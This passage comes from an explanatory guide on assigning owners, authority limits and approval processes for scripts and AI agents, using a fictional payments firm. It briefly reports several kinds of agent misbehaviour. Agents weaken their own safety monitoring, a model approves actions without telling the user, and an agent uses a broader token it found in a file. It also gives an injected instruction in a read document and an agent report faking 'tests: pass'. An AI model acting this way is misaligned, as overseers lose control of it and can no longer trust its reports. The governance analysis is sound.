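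Veza, another vendor, found far fewer. Its *2026 State of Identity & Access Report* classed 8% of identities as orphaned. According to the announcement on Business Wire, these were 824,000 accounts that had no human owner in personnel systems but could still use their permissions. This is the most reliable of the three figures because it is a clearly defined count. But the 8% is a share of all accounts, including those of human staff, so the rate for service accounts alone could be much higher.

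The only data on AI agents come from surveys. In one from the Cloud Security Alliance, 15% of organizations said that at least 76% of their agents had a defined owner, while 34% put the share between 26% and 50%. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also reported that 82% of organizations had unknown agents running and that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The survey covered 418 IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells protection for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. Respondents can only report on agents they know about, so the true figures may be worse.

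### A person, a role or a team

Tarnbrook's catalogue had a field for the owner's name, and most people entered their own. A named person is easy to contact, and the disputes team could have called the engineer before disconnecting its disks if she had still worked there. If 15% of staff leave each year and nobody updates the entries, 85% of the owners remain after one year and 72% (0.85 × 0.85) after two, which leaves 28% of the entries orphaned. After five years, 56% are orphaned. This assumes that owners leave at the same rate as other staff. It also ignores people who move to another team and lose their access, so entries probably go out of date faster in practice.

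Keeping owners current takes little work if the firm reassigns entries as people leave. With 180 entries and 15% annual turnover, about 27 entries lose their owner each year, or roughly two a month. A manager can reassign those two while the person who understands them is still around to explain them.

Naming a second person reduces the chance that everyone named has left after two years from 28% to about 8% (0.28 × 0.28), if the two leave independently of each other. The real chance is probably higher than 8% because colleagues often leave together. Tarnbrook's engineer and her manager, for example, left in the same year.

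If the listed owner is a role, such as head of storage, the entry stays valid when the holder changes, as long as the firm fills the post and records who holds it. The new holder may still inherit thirty automated actors without having heard of any of them. If the post stays empty, all thirty are left without an owner.

A team outlasts its members and can cover nights and holidays, but it can also fail to act on a warning, as the group that received Knight's 97 emails did. The usual solution is an on-call rotation, which puts one person at a time in charge of urgent problems. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) reports that individuals and on-call rotations were the two most important kinds of owner at Facebook. The paper also allows different owners for different purposes, so one group can review changes to a program while another handles its failures.

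Most of Tarnbrook's actors should probably have a team as their owner, with the team's lead answering for the actor and the team's rota receiving its alerts. Reorganizations will still leave some actors without an owner, so the firm has to treat closing a team as it treats a resignation.

### Sponsors and owners for AI agents

Some firms divide ownership between a business owner, who decides whether the automation should exist, and a technical owner, who keeps it working. Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's login directory that gives AI agents their own identities, has this division built in. The terms can be confusing because Microsoft uses "owner" only for the technical role and calls the business role "sponsor".

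| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for | The agent's purpose and whether to keep it | Its settings and credentials | The agent's place in the hierarchy |
| Required? | Yes, at least one | No | No |
| Who can hold the role | People and some kinds of group | People and software logins, but not groups | One person |
| Can switch the agent off? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can switch it back on? | No | Yes | No |
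| Can change its settings? | No | Yes | No |

A firm has someone who can stop and change an agent, and who must answer for it, only if it has filled both the owner and sponsor roles, and only the sponsor is compulsory. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records that until September 2026 the documentation also listed switching an agent back on among a sponsor's powers. A sponsor who stops an agent by mistake now needs an owner or an administrator to restore it, which may make a cautious sponsor slower to stop one.

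Dividing ownership between a sponsor and a technical owner is useful because the person who knows what an automated actor is for often shouldn't be changing its credentials. But each may then assume that the other is watching it. At Tarnbrook, a sponsor in the finance department would have seen a lower storage bill, and a technical owner would have seen a script that finished every night without errors. Neither would have had a reason to ask what was on the disks. A firm that divides ownership should at least record which of the two has final authority to stop the actor.

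Microsoft also accepts a software login as an owner, so that one program can manage another. If the owner is software, Bovens's forum would have nobody to question.

Making the sponsor compulsory ensures that the field is filled, but not necessarily with the right person. If someone creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, that person usually becomes the sponsor by default. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* rates assigning sponsors as medium effort because a firm may have to search many teams to find who is accountable. A group can also be a sponsor, in which case every member has the same rights. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) restricts which kinds of group can be sponsors so that queries about who is responsible for an agent return quickly. However, an agent can have up to 100 sponsors, and a list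 that long may be of little use even if it is returned quickly.

Microsoft's pages are hard to reconcile on what happens to agents when their sponsor leaves. Its deployment guidance warns that, unless a firm sets up notifications, the agents "silently transfer" to the sponsor's manager, who may not know about it. Its set-up instructions describe the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to the firm's procedure for leavers. According to Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks*, that task works only if the directory lists a manager for the person leaving. Administrators can find out what happens in their own set-up by assigning a test agent to a test user and then processing that user as a leaver. Even a successful transfer might not have helped Tarnbrook, where the manager left in the same year.

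Microsoft is also trialling rules for agents that people have stopped looking after. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the documentation, describes policies that set a minimum number of sponsors and require periodic reconfirmation. Another policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. That policy would not have caught Tarnbrook's cleanup script, which ran every night. The script itself applied the same kind of rule. An agent that prepares the annual accounts would reach the 90-day limit every year, although the 455-day limit leaves it enough time to avoid deletion. Periodic reconfirmation would have suited the cleanup script better, because after 2024 nobody would have replied to the request.

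Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains that administrators can see every agent identity in one place, with its owners, sponsors and permissions. That list covers only agents with an identity in the directory. An agent that picks up a token from a file, as PocketOS's did, can act without a directory identity.

### Finding an owner in the records

Tarnbrook has 87 actors with no current owner. Nobody registered 60 of them, and the owners of the other 27 have left. For some of the 87, nobody will remember who set them up.

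Facebook had this problem on a much larger scale, with many millions of files, data tables and other items, and built a system called Ownesty to suggest owners for them. Ahlgren and colleagues define an owner as a set of people who take responsibility for an item. Facebook already had procedures to keep that set from being empty. Ownesty addressed the harder problem of whether the people in it were the most suitable.

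The system used logs of who had worked on what, such as who had used an administration tool on a database, to derive measurable facts about each pairing of an item with a possible owner. The team trained the models on past cases in which people had accepted or rejected a suggested owner. For a new item, simple rules could often narrow the field to between 3 and 100 candidates, whom the system then ranked. A person accepted or rejected the suggestion, and that decision became another training example. The team favoured decision trees because people can follow how these models reach a result, and someone who receives an unfamiliar item will want to know why it was assigned to them.

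The paper gives no accuracy figures. Its most useful result is that Facebook made about 10,000 changes of owner in four months among about 100,000 scheduled data pipelines, largely because it was working hard to correct ownership. Ahlgren and colleagues also acknowledge that some items have no clear owner, since the best candidate may have just left or several people may be equally suitable. People can also refuse, delegate or escalate a suggestion for reasons that aren't logged.

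Several vendors now sell software that suggests owners. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) surveys these products. Datadog's, for example, weighs labels, naming and the log of who created a resource, then suggests one owner and shows the evidence. Brinqa's learns from a firm's existing assignments, so it presumably repeats any mistakes in them. None of the surveyed products had a published method for measuring accuracy.

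Gilat and colleagues at the security company Sola Security built and tested a system that uses AI agents to search a firm's tickets, code history, logs and staff directories to find who owns a resource. It never accepts a service account as an owner. If a pipeline created a server, the system traces the pipeline run to the code change or ticket behind it and looks for the people there. It may return several people, and the evaluation grades them by how closely they are tied to the resource, so someone who built or runs it scores highest and someone mentioned in passing scores very low.

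They tested the system on 100 cloud resources at one organization, where nobody used the standard owner labels. They gave the same task to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with access to the live systems but no briefing about the organization. They scored both by the share of verified people each one found, giving more weight to people with closer ties to the resource. Their system scored 92.1% and Claude Code 54.8%. When a resource's name or description pointed to someone, both nearly always found that person. They differed on the resources without such a clue, where the system found 117 of the 123 people who worked directly on them and Claude Code found 47. The cost was about 63 cents per resource, not counting the set-up.

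These scores are probably too high. The set of correct answers included only people whom at least one of the two systems had found, so neither system lost points for an owner they both missed. A language model did most of the checking, and nobody has tried the system at a second organization.

Working on something also differs from agreeing to answer for it. For Tarnbrook's cleanup script, a system like this would rule out the engineer and her manager, because it excludes people who have left. It would probably propose the colleague who copied her permissions in 2022. That colleague is a sensible person to ask, but may never have had any say over what the script deletes. Suggestions for all 87 actors would cost about $55, at 63 cents each, but the conversations that follow will cost much more.

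### Can the owner do the job?

The 153 actors listed with a current employee's name meet only the easiest requirement. Their owners must also be able to control them.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of how to evaluate and run such agents, Jarmak (2026) divides control into authority, access, tooling and time. A person may have the authority to cancel a deployment but no access to the information that would show it needs cancelling. A command to undo the damage may exist, but the action may become irreversible before anyone has read the evidence. If any of the four is missing, the firm can supply it or move the responsibility to whoever already has control.

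Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for this advice is thin. It consists of a conceptual paper and interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, and it does not establish a pass mark. But a firm can learn whether a particular person can stop a particular script without a large study, by asking them to try. Jarmak recommends testing a real action with the role's own login, because a demonstration by an administrator does not show whether anyone else can stop the script.

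Tarnbrook puts each proposed owner through four checks.

1. The owner pauses the actor with their own login, then starts it again.
2. The firm sends a test alert and sees whether it reaches the owner, and how soon.
3. The owner explains what the actor is for, what would go wrong if it stopped, and who would suffer if it acted on the wrong thing.
4. The firm works out how long the owner has between learning of an action and losing the chance to prevent or reverse it, and whether they have the access and the working hours to use that time.

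The platform engineer who was on call when the archive disappeared can pause the script and receives its messages, but he fails the third and fourth checks because he couldn't tell what the disks held or act before they were gone. Nobody else at Tarnbrook hears about the deletion in time either, so the firm has to change the job rather than reassign responsibility for it. It makes the platform team the owner, makes the team's lead answerable for the script, and has the script send its list before it deletes anything. The lead must also find out which teams keep idle disks on purpose. These details go into the ownership record, a structured entry that software can check.

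The working hours in the fourth check matter more as the list grows. If reviewing one actor takes half an hour each quarter, a lead who accepts 40 of them has taken on 20 hours of work a quarter. A lead who signs for all 40 in an afternoon has probably overlooked that workload.

Jarmak also suggests interviewing the people around a system and comparing what they believe about it with how it behaves. At Tarnbrook, this could be as simple as asking the disputes team whom they would call before disconnecting a disk, then calling that person.

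Some of the 87 actors will have no willing owner. The usual remedy is to switch such an actor off reversibly and wait to see who complains. The wait has to be longer than the longest interval between the actor's runs, because a yearly job can seem unused for eleven months. Switching an actor off is also an operational action, and it is risky when nobody understands the actor, so the head of engineering signs for each shutdown herself.

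## Setting limits and deciding which actions need approval

The platform team now owns Tarnbrook's cleanup script, and the team's lead can pause it. But the script still runs under a service account that can delete any volume in the firm. The lead has to write down what the script may do, get the firm's systems to enforce that limit, and decide which actions a person should approve before they run.

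### The parts of an authority boundary

A usable authority boundary has seven parts. The last column below gives the lead's boundary for the cleanup script, which now saves a snapshot (a copy the firm can use to rebuild a volume) before each deletion.

| Part | What it settles | Boundary for the cleanup script |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | What the actor may do | List volumes, save a snapshot, delete a volume |
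| Target systems | Where it may do it | Only volumes that the team using them has labelled disposable |
| Size limit | How much it may do at once | Five volumes a night; if more qualify, it deletes none |
| Conditions | What must be true first | No server has used the volume for 30 days, its team received the list a week ago, and the snapshot is complete |
| Expiry | When the authority ends | 30 June 2027, unless the lead renews it |
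| Escalation | Who decides a case outside the limits | The platform engineer on call, then the lead; the script deletes nothing while it waits |
| Revocation | Who can withdraw the authority, and how fast | The engineer on call or the lead can disable the service account, which stops the script before its next deletion |

The boundary lists the volumes that the script may delete because a list of forbidden volumes would not have protected the evidence archive. The disputes team did not know about the script, so it would never have asked for the archive to be added to such a list. Under the new rule, if a team forgets to label a volume, the script keeps it and the firm pays some storage fees.

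If a list exceeds the size limit, the script refuses the entire list, which gives somebody a reason to look at it. If the script had instead stopped after five volumes each night, it would have deleted the archive's eleven disks over three nights.

The firm must keep each snapshot for longer than it takes someone to notice a mistake. The disputes team opens its archive once a quarter, so it might not have noticed for 60 days that the script had deleted its disks. An undo period of 48 hours, like the one on Railway's dashboard, would have been too short. Tarnbrook keeps its snapshots for 100 days under a rule that the script cannot change, which reduces the saving on storage. Even 100 days would be too short for a team that opened its disks only once a year.

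An expiry date makes a current employee reconsider an old decision, as does the periodic reconfirmation that Microsoft is trialling. Letting a cleanup job lapse is harmless, but if a job that renews security certificates lapses, a website could go offline. The firm should warn the owner of such a job well before the expiry date and escalate if nobody answers.

In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) formalize such a boundary for AI agents. Their "grant" specifies who issued the authority, who holds it and for which task. It can also set a budget, a number of uses, and how far the holder may pass the authority on. They define its limits by effects because a permission names only an operation. Permission to send mail, for example, doesn't specify which mail or to whom. At Tarnbrook, the same delete command can remove either a scratch disk or the only copy of a shop's evidence.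 Wei and Xiong prove several properties of their model but haven't measured how it performs in a deployed system.

A documented procedure for revoking permissions may not work in practice. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for AI agents. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. They also tested commercial products in mid-2026 and found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not withdraw access to a folder from a session that already had it. The lead at Tarnbrook should test disabling the service account during a harmless run before relying on it to stop the automation. Even if revocation works, it only prevents further actions, so recovering the deleted volumes would still require a snapshot.

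### The overlap of three permissions

The cleanup script does one job on a schedule, so one limit is enough. An AI agent that takes requests from many people is harder to limit, because what it should do depends partly on who is asking. Petr Svoboda, founder of the software platform CodeNOW, proposes in TechFinitive's *AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences* that an agent's authority should be the overlap of what the user delegated to it, what the user may currently do, and what the platform's policy permits in the circumstances.

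Suppose Tarnbrook gives its staff an agent that manages storage. It should act only when all three checks pass.

| Request | Agent's own permissions | Requester's rights | Platform policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disputes analyst wants a bigger disputes volume | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| The analyst wants to delete a payments volume | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| A senior engineer wants to change staff logins | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
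| The engineer wants to delete a live volume during a month-end freeze | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

Without the check on the requester, the analyst could delete a payments volume by asking the agent to do it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Without limits of its own, the agent could do everything a senior engineer can, which is how the cleanup script got unrestricted access to the firm's disks. The platform policy lets the firm forbid changes on a particular night even when both the agent and the requester could normally make them.

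The agent must use the requester's current rights, so that it loses a permission when the requester does. This is awkward for scheduled jobs, because nobody requests each run. If Tarnbrook had tied the cleanup script to the engineer's current rights, the script would have stopped when she left, and the evidence would have survived. But a payroll job she had set up would have stopped too. A scheduled job should probably use the rights of the team that owns it, which is another reason to keep the owner's entry current.

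Agents can also pass work to other agents. Wei and Xiong require each handover to keep or narrow the authority, so no agent further down the chain can hold more than the first grant allowed. Limits on quantity need an extra safeguard, because two agents that are each allowed one purchase can make two between them. Similarly, two copies of the cleanup script could delete ten volumes a night unless they share a count.

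None of this works if the receiving system can't identify the requester. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to AI agents over the internet, which found that about 41% exposed tools without authentication. The overlap also narrows very little when the requester has every permission, as the founder of a small company often does. The agent's own permissions and the platform's policy must then set the limits.

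### Limits in permissions and limits in prompts

A firm can state a limit in the prompt (the written instructions it gives an agent) or enforce it in the system that receives the agent's commands. Michael and Roesner classify 21 permission systems partly by this difference. At one extreme, nothing enforces the limit, and the system relies on the agent's best efforts. Some systems ask a second AI model to judge each action. Twelve have what they call deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code applies the rule or the user decides.

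A limit in a prompt is weaker than one the system enforces, because the agent may also read text that conflicts with it. In an example from Wei and Xiong, an agent has authority to send a summary to Alice, and a document it reads says "also copy finance-bob". If only the prompt limits the agent, it may send Bob the summary. If the mail system checks each recipient against the authority the agent was given, the message to Bob fails whatever the agent concluded. With that check, text the agent reads can still influence which permitted actions it takes, but cannot add to them. Agents can also misread their instructions when nobody is attacking them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

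Enforcement is reliable only if every action passes through the check and the check has an accurate description of what each command does. Wei and Xiong admit that accurate descriptions are hard to get for other companies' services, and that a wrong one fails silently. For example, if deleting a volume also deletes its snapshots and the description omits this, the check will approve a command the firm meant to forbid.

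Permissions are also often too coarse. A system can implement a decision to "send this summary to Alice" as a credential for sending mail, and then check only that the credential is valid, so the agent could send mail to anyone. Prompts are therefore still useful for limits that the permission system cannot express. The firm should assume that the agent will sometimes break a limit set only in a prompt, and consider whether it could accept the consequences.

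The agent must also be unable to bypass its permissions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, advises keeping credentials and general command lines out of the model's reach. Limiting an account's permissions does little if the agent can find and use a broader token in a file, as PocketOS's agent did.

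A setting that is supposed to require human approval may still allow actions without it. When Michael and Roesner tested Anthropic's Claude chatbot, a model sometimes approved actions by itself under the "Needs approval" setting, without telling the user. In one test, it approved the creation of an email draft. Users could not turn off this automatic approval without blocking the tool altogether.

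### Approving each action or a class of actions

A person can decide on each action just before it happens (individual approval) or decide in advance that an automated actor may carry out any action of a certain kind within its boundary (class approval). Svoboda argues that class approval keeps the human judgement but moves it earlier, whereas having a person decide on every action recreates the queue that automation was supposed to remove.

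People seem to be bad at reviewing actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. But in a test summarized by the developer site Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers blocked roughly 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

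Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. Perhaps a single command gives a reviewer too little information to see the danger. Anthropic was promoting the classifier when it released these figures, so an independent test would be useful.

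Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A plan sets out several steps before any of them happens, so approving a plan is closer to class approval than approving a single command is. Users apparently think harder about plans than about single commands, though they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

Which kind of approval an action needs depends on how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it in time.

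| | Small possible damage | Large possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo it in time | Approve the class and check a sample, e.g. restarting one of twenty identical servers | Approve the class in small steps with an automatic stop, e.g. installing a new version on one server before the others |
| Nobody can undo it in time | Approve the class with a low limit, e.g. sending one customer a routine email | Approve each action, e.g. deleting a live volume that has no snapshot |

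A firm should judge whether it can reverse an action's consequences in time, as well as the command itself. Svoboda's article for TechFinitive opens with an imagined transport system that changes its own scheduling settings. Eight hours later, staff discover that the system has been miscalculating customs tariffs on one import route, and shipments are backing up. Somebody could presumably restore the old settings in a minute, but the shipments would still be late.

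The firm can sometimes make an action reversible. Because the cleanup script has snapshots and a size limit, the firm can approve its deletions as a class instead of having a person approve each one. Most of what agents do may already be easy to reverse. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that only a tiny fraction of agents' actions had irreversible consequences, such as messages to outside recipients. That fraction can still amount to many actions at a firm that runs agents all day.

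### What the survey of service operations found

Zhao and colleagues give the best overview of how much authority AI systems have actually exercised over running services. They graded 22 systems built on language models by the most each one did in published tests without a new human decision.

| Level | What the system does | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Scores or ranks data that people supply | 0 |
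| L1 | Gives advice | 14 |
| L2 | Chooses what to investigate but changes nothing | 6 |
| L3 | Carries out a limited action after a person approves it | 0 |
| L4 | Carries out reversible actions of a kind that people approved in advance | 2 |

No system in the survey was at L3, so the survey cannot show whether individual or class approval works better. Evidence for the two L4 systems is also limited. Nissist carries out the actions that its tools support and passes the rest to engineers. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, but did not analyse how to undo its actions. STRATUS can roll back its changes, but the evidence for it comes from test environments. Neither system has been evaluated in a controlled comparison during live use.

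Narya, which does not use a language model, is the only system in the wider literature with such evidence. It predicts virtual machine failures and chooses from a small set of preventive actions. Its developers measured the outcomes over fifteen months in production. Zhao and colleagues think the evidence is strong because the range of actions is narrow. They expect higher authority to consist of "many narrow envelopes" rather than one agent that can do everything.

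For a firm's first automated action, they recommend something frequent, reversible and automatically testable. A frequent action produces enough results to judge. The cleanup script runs every night and can be reversed with snapshots, but it is hard to test because a successful deletion looks the same whether the disk held rubbish or evidence. Restarting a crashed server would be a better first choice for Tarnbrook. The restart command's success message cannot show whether the service has recovered, but a health check can do so within minutes.

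Zhao and colleagues also treat an agent's authority as temporary. If the agent starts attempting unsupported actions, or the data it relies on changes, they would return it to "shadow mode", in which it watches live incidents without changing anything. Tarnbrook never reconsidered the authority it gave the cleanup script in 2022.

### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that individual approval breaks down altogether when automation produces decisions faster than people can review them. They call the result a responsibility vacuum and define it formally for a decision D:

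ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

The definition applies when a decision took effect and no person or other entity had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Authority is a formal right to trigger the decision, recognized by the organization. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision rests on, what it will do and how it might fail, so an expert with no time lacks capacity. The definition covers decisions that are irreversible or bind outsiders, and the argument excludes reversible or low-stakes actions.

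G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, and H is the number that a reviewer can properly understand in that period. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand each decision and fairly answer for it. As G rises above H, the reviewer has less time for each decision. Once G exceeds H multiplied by some threshold τ, the time per decision falls below the minimum needed to understand it. Romanchuk and Bondar describe this as a sudden change of regime rather than a gradual loss of quality.

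Beyond the threshold, the reviewer still approves or rejects each change, but relies on signals such as a green tick from the automated tests instead of understanding the change. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. To show how unreliable such signals can be, they give a short program that accepts an agent's work if the agent's report contains the text "tests: pass", whether or not anyone ran the tests. After a failure, the reviewer cites the tests, but the test result rests on the agent's report, and nobody both authorized the change and understood it.

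An approver who has no realistic chance of catching a fault risks becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. This can happen even in a firm that has an owner, a limit and a named approver for every action, and so may look accountable.

The conclusion depends on five conditions:

1. G can exceed any fixed H.
2. Approval requires a recorded human act.
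3. Nobody owns decisions in batches.
4. The organization favours speed over careful review.
5. Authority attaches to individual decisions.

The conclusion follows almost automatically from these conditions, because if G can grow without limit and H cannot, G will eventually exceed any multiple of H. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data, and their examples are schematic. They say they need only show that τ exists, not find its value. That is enough for their argument but of little help to a firm, which needs to know whether it has crossed the threshold.

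The test that Hyrax describes comes closest to measuring whether review gets worse under load, and the fall from 17% to 5% fits that idea. But two figures aren't enough to distinguish a sudden collapse from a steady decline, and the testers did poorly even at the start, which suggests that a low workload doesn't guarantee understanding.

Evidence from code review is also mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports on 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and most of the rest were reviewed only by other agents. A human reviewer appeared in only about 16% of the total, which suggests that human oversight was largely missing.

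In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that human reviewers took part in about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's, which makes the agents' rate less striking. About 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2% on people's changes. A missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a developer can read a change without commenting. The study measured neither G nor H.

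The third and fifth conditions are choices that a firm can change. Romanchuk and Bondar accept this and describe three options. The firm can slow the automation down until people can keep up, make someone answerable for whole batches or systems, or let the automation decide and accept liability as an organization. Class approval with a named owner is a version of the second option. They draw a historical comparison with high-frequency trading, where regulators responded to failures with circuit breakers and other system-wide controls.

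H may be less fixed than the argument suggests. Suppose a review at Tarnbrook takes ten minutes mainly because the reviewer has to find out which team uses a disk. If a tool displayed the team and the date of last use, the review might take three minutes, and H would more than triple. Romanchuk and Bondar reply that better tools only move the threshold, because G can always grow further. In theory it can, but a payments firm needs only a limited number of changes a day. Romanchuk and Bondar might also object that the display is just another substitute for understanding. That objection seems right if the reviewer never opens the underlying records, but too strict if the display answers the question the reviewer would have asked.

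Whoever submits a change can also make it easier to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests by AI agents. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence beyond the automated tests, and someone identifiable to own the code afterwards, but they did not reject such changes on principle. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and H falls. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of review than code by people. A firm can protect its reviewers by sending back requests that lack the information respondents wanted.

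### Do more automated checks make review worse?

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks widens the gap between approving a change and understanding it. In their account, firms usually add more checks after a failure. Reviewers with no extra time then look at the test results, which are quick to read, instead of the change itself. Over time they also lose the habit of examining the code, so H shrinks.

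Research on continuous integration, the practice of automatically building and testing each change, only partly supports the claim. In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that adopted a popular continuous integration service. Developers discussed pull requests less afterwards, and a fall in updates to those pull requests could not explain the change. Reviewers may have been relying on the tests, as Romanchuk and Bondar would predict, or the tests may have caught trivial mistakes that reviewers would otherwise have pointed out.

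However, in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, Rahman and Roy (2018) examined about 578,000 automated builds and found that new people were more likely to join a review when the build succeeded. Developers quoted in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) said that the tests filtered out broken changes and let reviewers concentrate on logic, security and design. One said that reviewers get only "one bit of information" from the tests and still have to read the code.

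The claim is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies measured whether reviewers understood what they approved, and none tested the volume of changes that AI agents can produce.

It also treats every check as a signal to the reviewer, but some checks reduce the reviewer's work. A developer in the 2023 study said, "we do not even start reviews before CI is green". If Tarnbrook's systems block a request to delete an unlabelled volume, nobody has to review it, so G falls. A check that only adds another green tick to the reviewer's screen leaves G unchanged and may well encourage ritual review.

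### Tarnbrook's approval queue

Suppose Tarnbrook's automated actors send the platform team 120 actions a day for approval, and a proper review takes 10 minutes. Reviewing them all properly would take 20 hours a day, but the team can spare only six, enough for 36 reviews. If the reviewers split that time equally among all 120 actions, each gets 3 minutes.

They could instead review 36 actions a day properly and leave the other 84 waiting, but the backlog would reach 420 after a five-day week. To review all 120 properly, they would need another 14 hours of reviewing time a day, or about two more full-time engineers.

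The lead finds that 90 of the 120 actions in the queue are reversible and could do little damage. The firm approves these by class, and the team reviews a random 5% of them afterward, an average of 4.5 a day.

| | Approve all 120 individually | Approve 90 by class |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reviews a day | 120 | 30 |
| Sampled reviews a day | 0 | 4.5 |
| Total reviews a day | 120 | 34.5 |
| Capacity at 10 minutes each | 36 | 36 |
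| Time available per review | 3 minutes | 10.4 minutes |

The new arrangement only just fits. Two more irreversible actions a day would raise the total to 36.5, and doubling the sample to 10% would raise it to 39. The lead chose 5% based on what the team could handle, so it may not be enough.

A 5% sample is good at finding a rule that has gone badly wrong but poor at finding rare mistakes. If one in ten of the pre-approved actions is a mistake, the team has a more than 90% chance of seeing at least one within a working week. If only one action a day is wrong, there is a 36% chance that the team will see none in 20 working days. If the eleven archive disks had been in the sampled group, the team would have had a 43% chance of picking at least one, but only after the script had deleted them all. The label, the size limit and the snapshots protect the archive much better than the sample does.

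Reviewers now have the full 10 minutes for each of the 30 remaining actions, but they may still miss a dangerous one. Tarnbrook can check by putting a fake dangerous request into the queue each week, set up so that approving it changes nothing, and counting how many the reviewers stop. After a year it would have about 50 results, enough to tell whether the reviewers catch most of them or, like the testers in Hyrax's account, hardly any.

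## Writing ownership and limits as data that software can check

The lead has written the cleanup script's authority boundary as a table in a document. People can read it, but no program can compare it with the permissions the service account holds, and nobody at Tarnbrook will reread 240 such tables every week. The firm's old catalogue had the same weakness. It accepted any text in the owner field and still displayed the engineer's name a year after she left.

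### What a program needs from a record

A program can check a record only if each fact has a fixed place. Software can't do much with "Ask platform, probably Marta" in a comments box, even if it's accurate. Programmers therefore write a schema, which lists the fields a record must contain and the kind of value each one takes. SchemaStore, a public collection of schemas, has one for the software catalogue Backstage. A Backstage entry for a piece of software fails the check if the section that holds the owner is missing.

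A schema can confirm that someone filled in the owner field, but not that the owner exists. To check that, a program needs an identifier it can look up in another system. Spotify's *Entity References* explains that each entry in Backstage has a unique combination of kind, namespace and name, so the owner field can point to one user or group. Tarnbrook identifies people by staff number, because names change and two employees can have the same name. A program can look up the number in the personnel system to check whether the person has left. This lookup catches many errors. When Gilat and colleagues tested their system for finding owners, the checks rejected 12 of the people it proposed, and 8 of those had left the organization or did not appear in its directories.

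The program also needs a question with a definite answer, such as whether the review date has passed. One line of code can test that, but no code can test whether an owner "reviews the script regularly".

Two recent proposals apply this to AI agents. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests a register of agents. Each entry names an owner, who states the agent's purpose in one line. The agent gets only the permissions that purpose requires, and it stops on a set date unless someone renews the entry. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would put an agent's limits in a public registry: the assets it may trade, a cap (for example, $10,000) and an end date. Anyone dealing with the agent could check its authority before accepting an order.

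### What the existing formats can hold

Most firms already keep some ownership data, in formats that people designed for other purposes.

| Format | Owner | Limits | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-owner file | Yes, for files of code | No | No |
| Backstage catalogue | Yes, one for each component | No standard field | No standard field |
| Cloud tags and Kubernetes labels | If someone adds one | As short text | As short text |
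| OSCAL | Yes, through roles | As a description | As an added property |

A code-owner file pairs a pattern, such as every file in a folder, with the people or teams who are responsible for it. GitHub's *About code owners* says the site asks those owners for a review whenever a pull request changes a matching file. Administrators can also require an owner's approval before anyone merges the change. The file has no fields for a purpose, a limit or a date. It also covers only the script's code, and the 2025 change at Tarnbrook was not to the code.

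Mistakes in these files are easy to miss. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, and it assigns nobody if a named owner doesn't exist or lacks write access. If someone leaves the owner blank for a folder, anyone with write access can approve changes there. GitHub does highlight syntax errors on the file's page and lets other programs retrieve a list of them, so a firm can check for them automatically.

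Backstage comes closer to what Tarnbrook needs. Its *Descriptor Format of Catalog Entities* requires every component to have one owner, usually a team, with ultimate responsibility for it and the authority and ability to maintain it. But the owner field is mainly for display, and Backstage advises against using it to grant access. The format also has a field for dependencies. If the disputes team had listed its evidence disks there, the cleanup script could have looked them up before deleting anything. A firm can add its own fields for limits and review dates, though general tools may not be able to use them.

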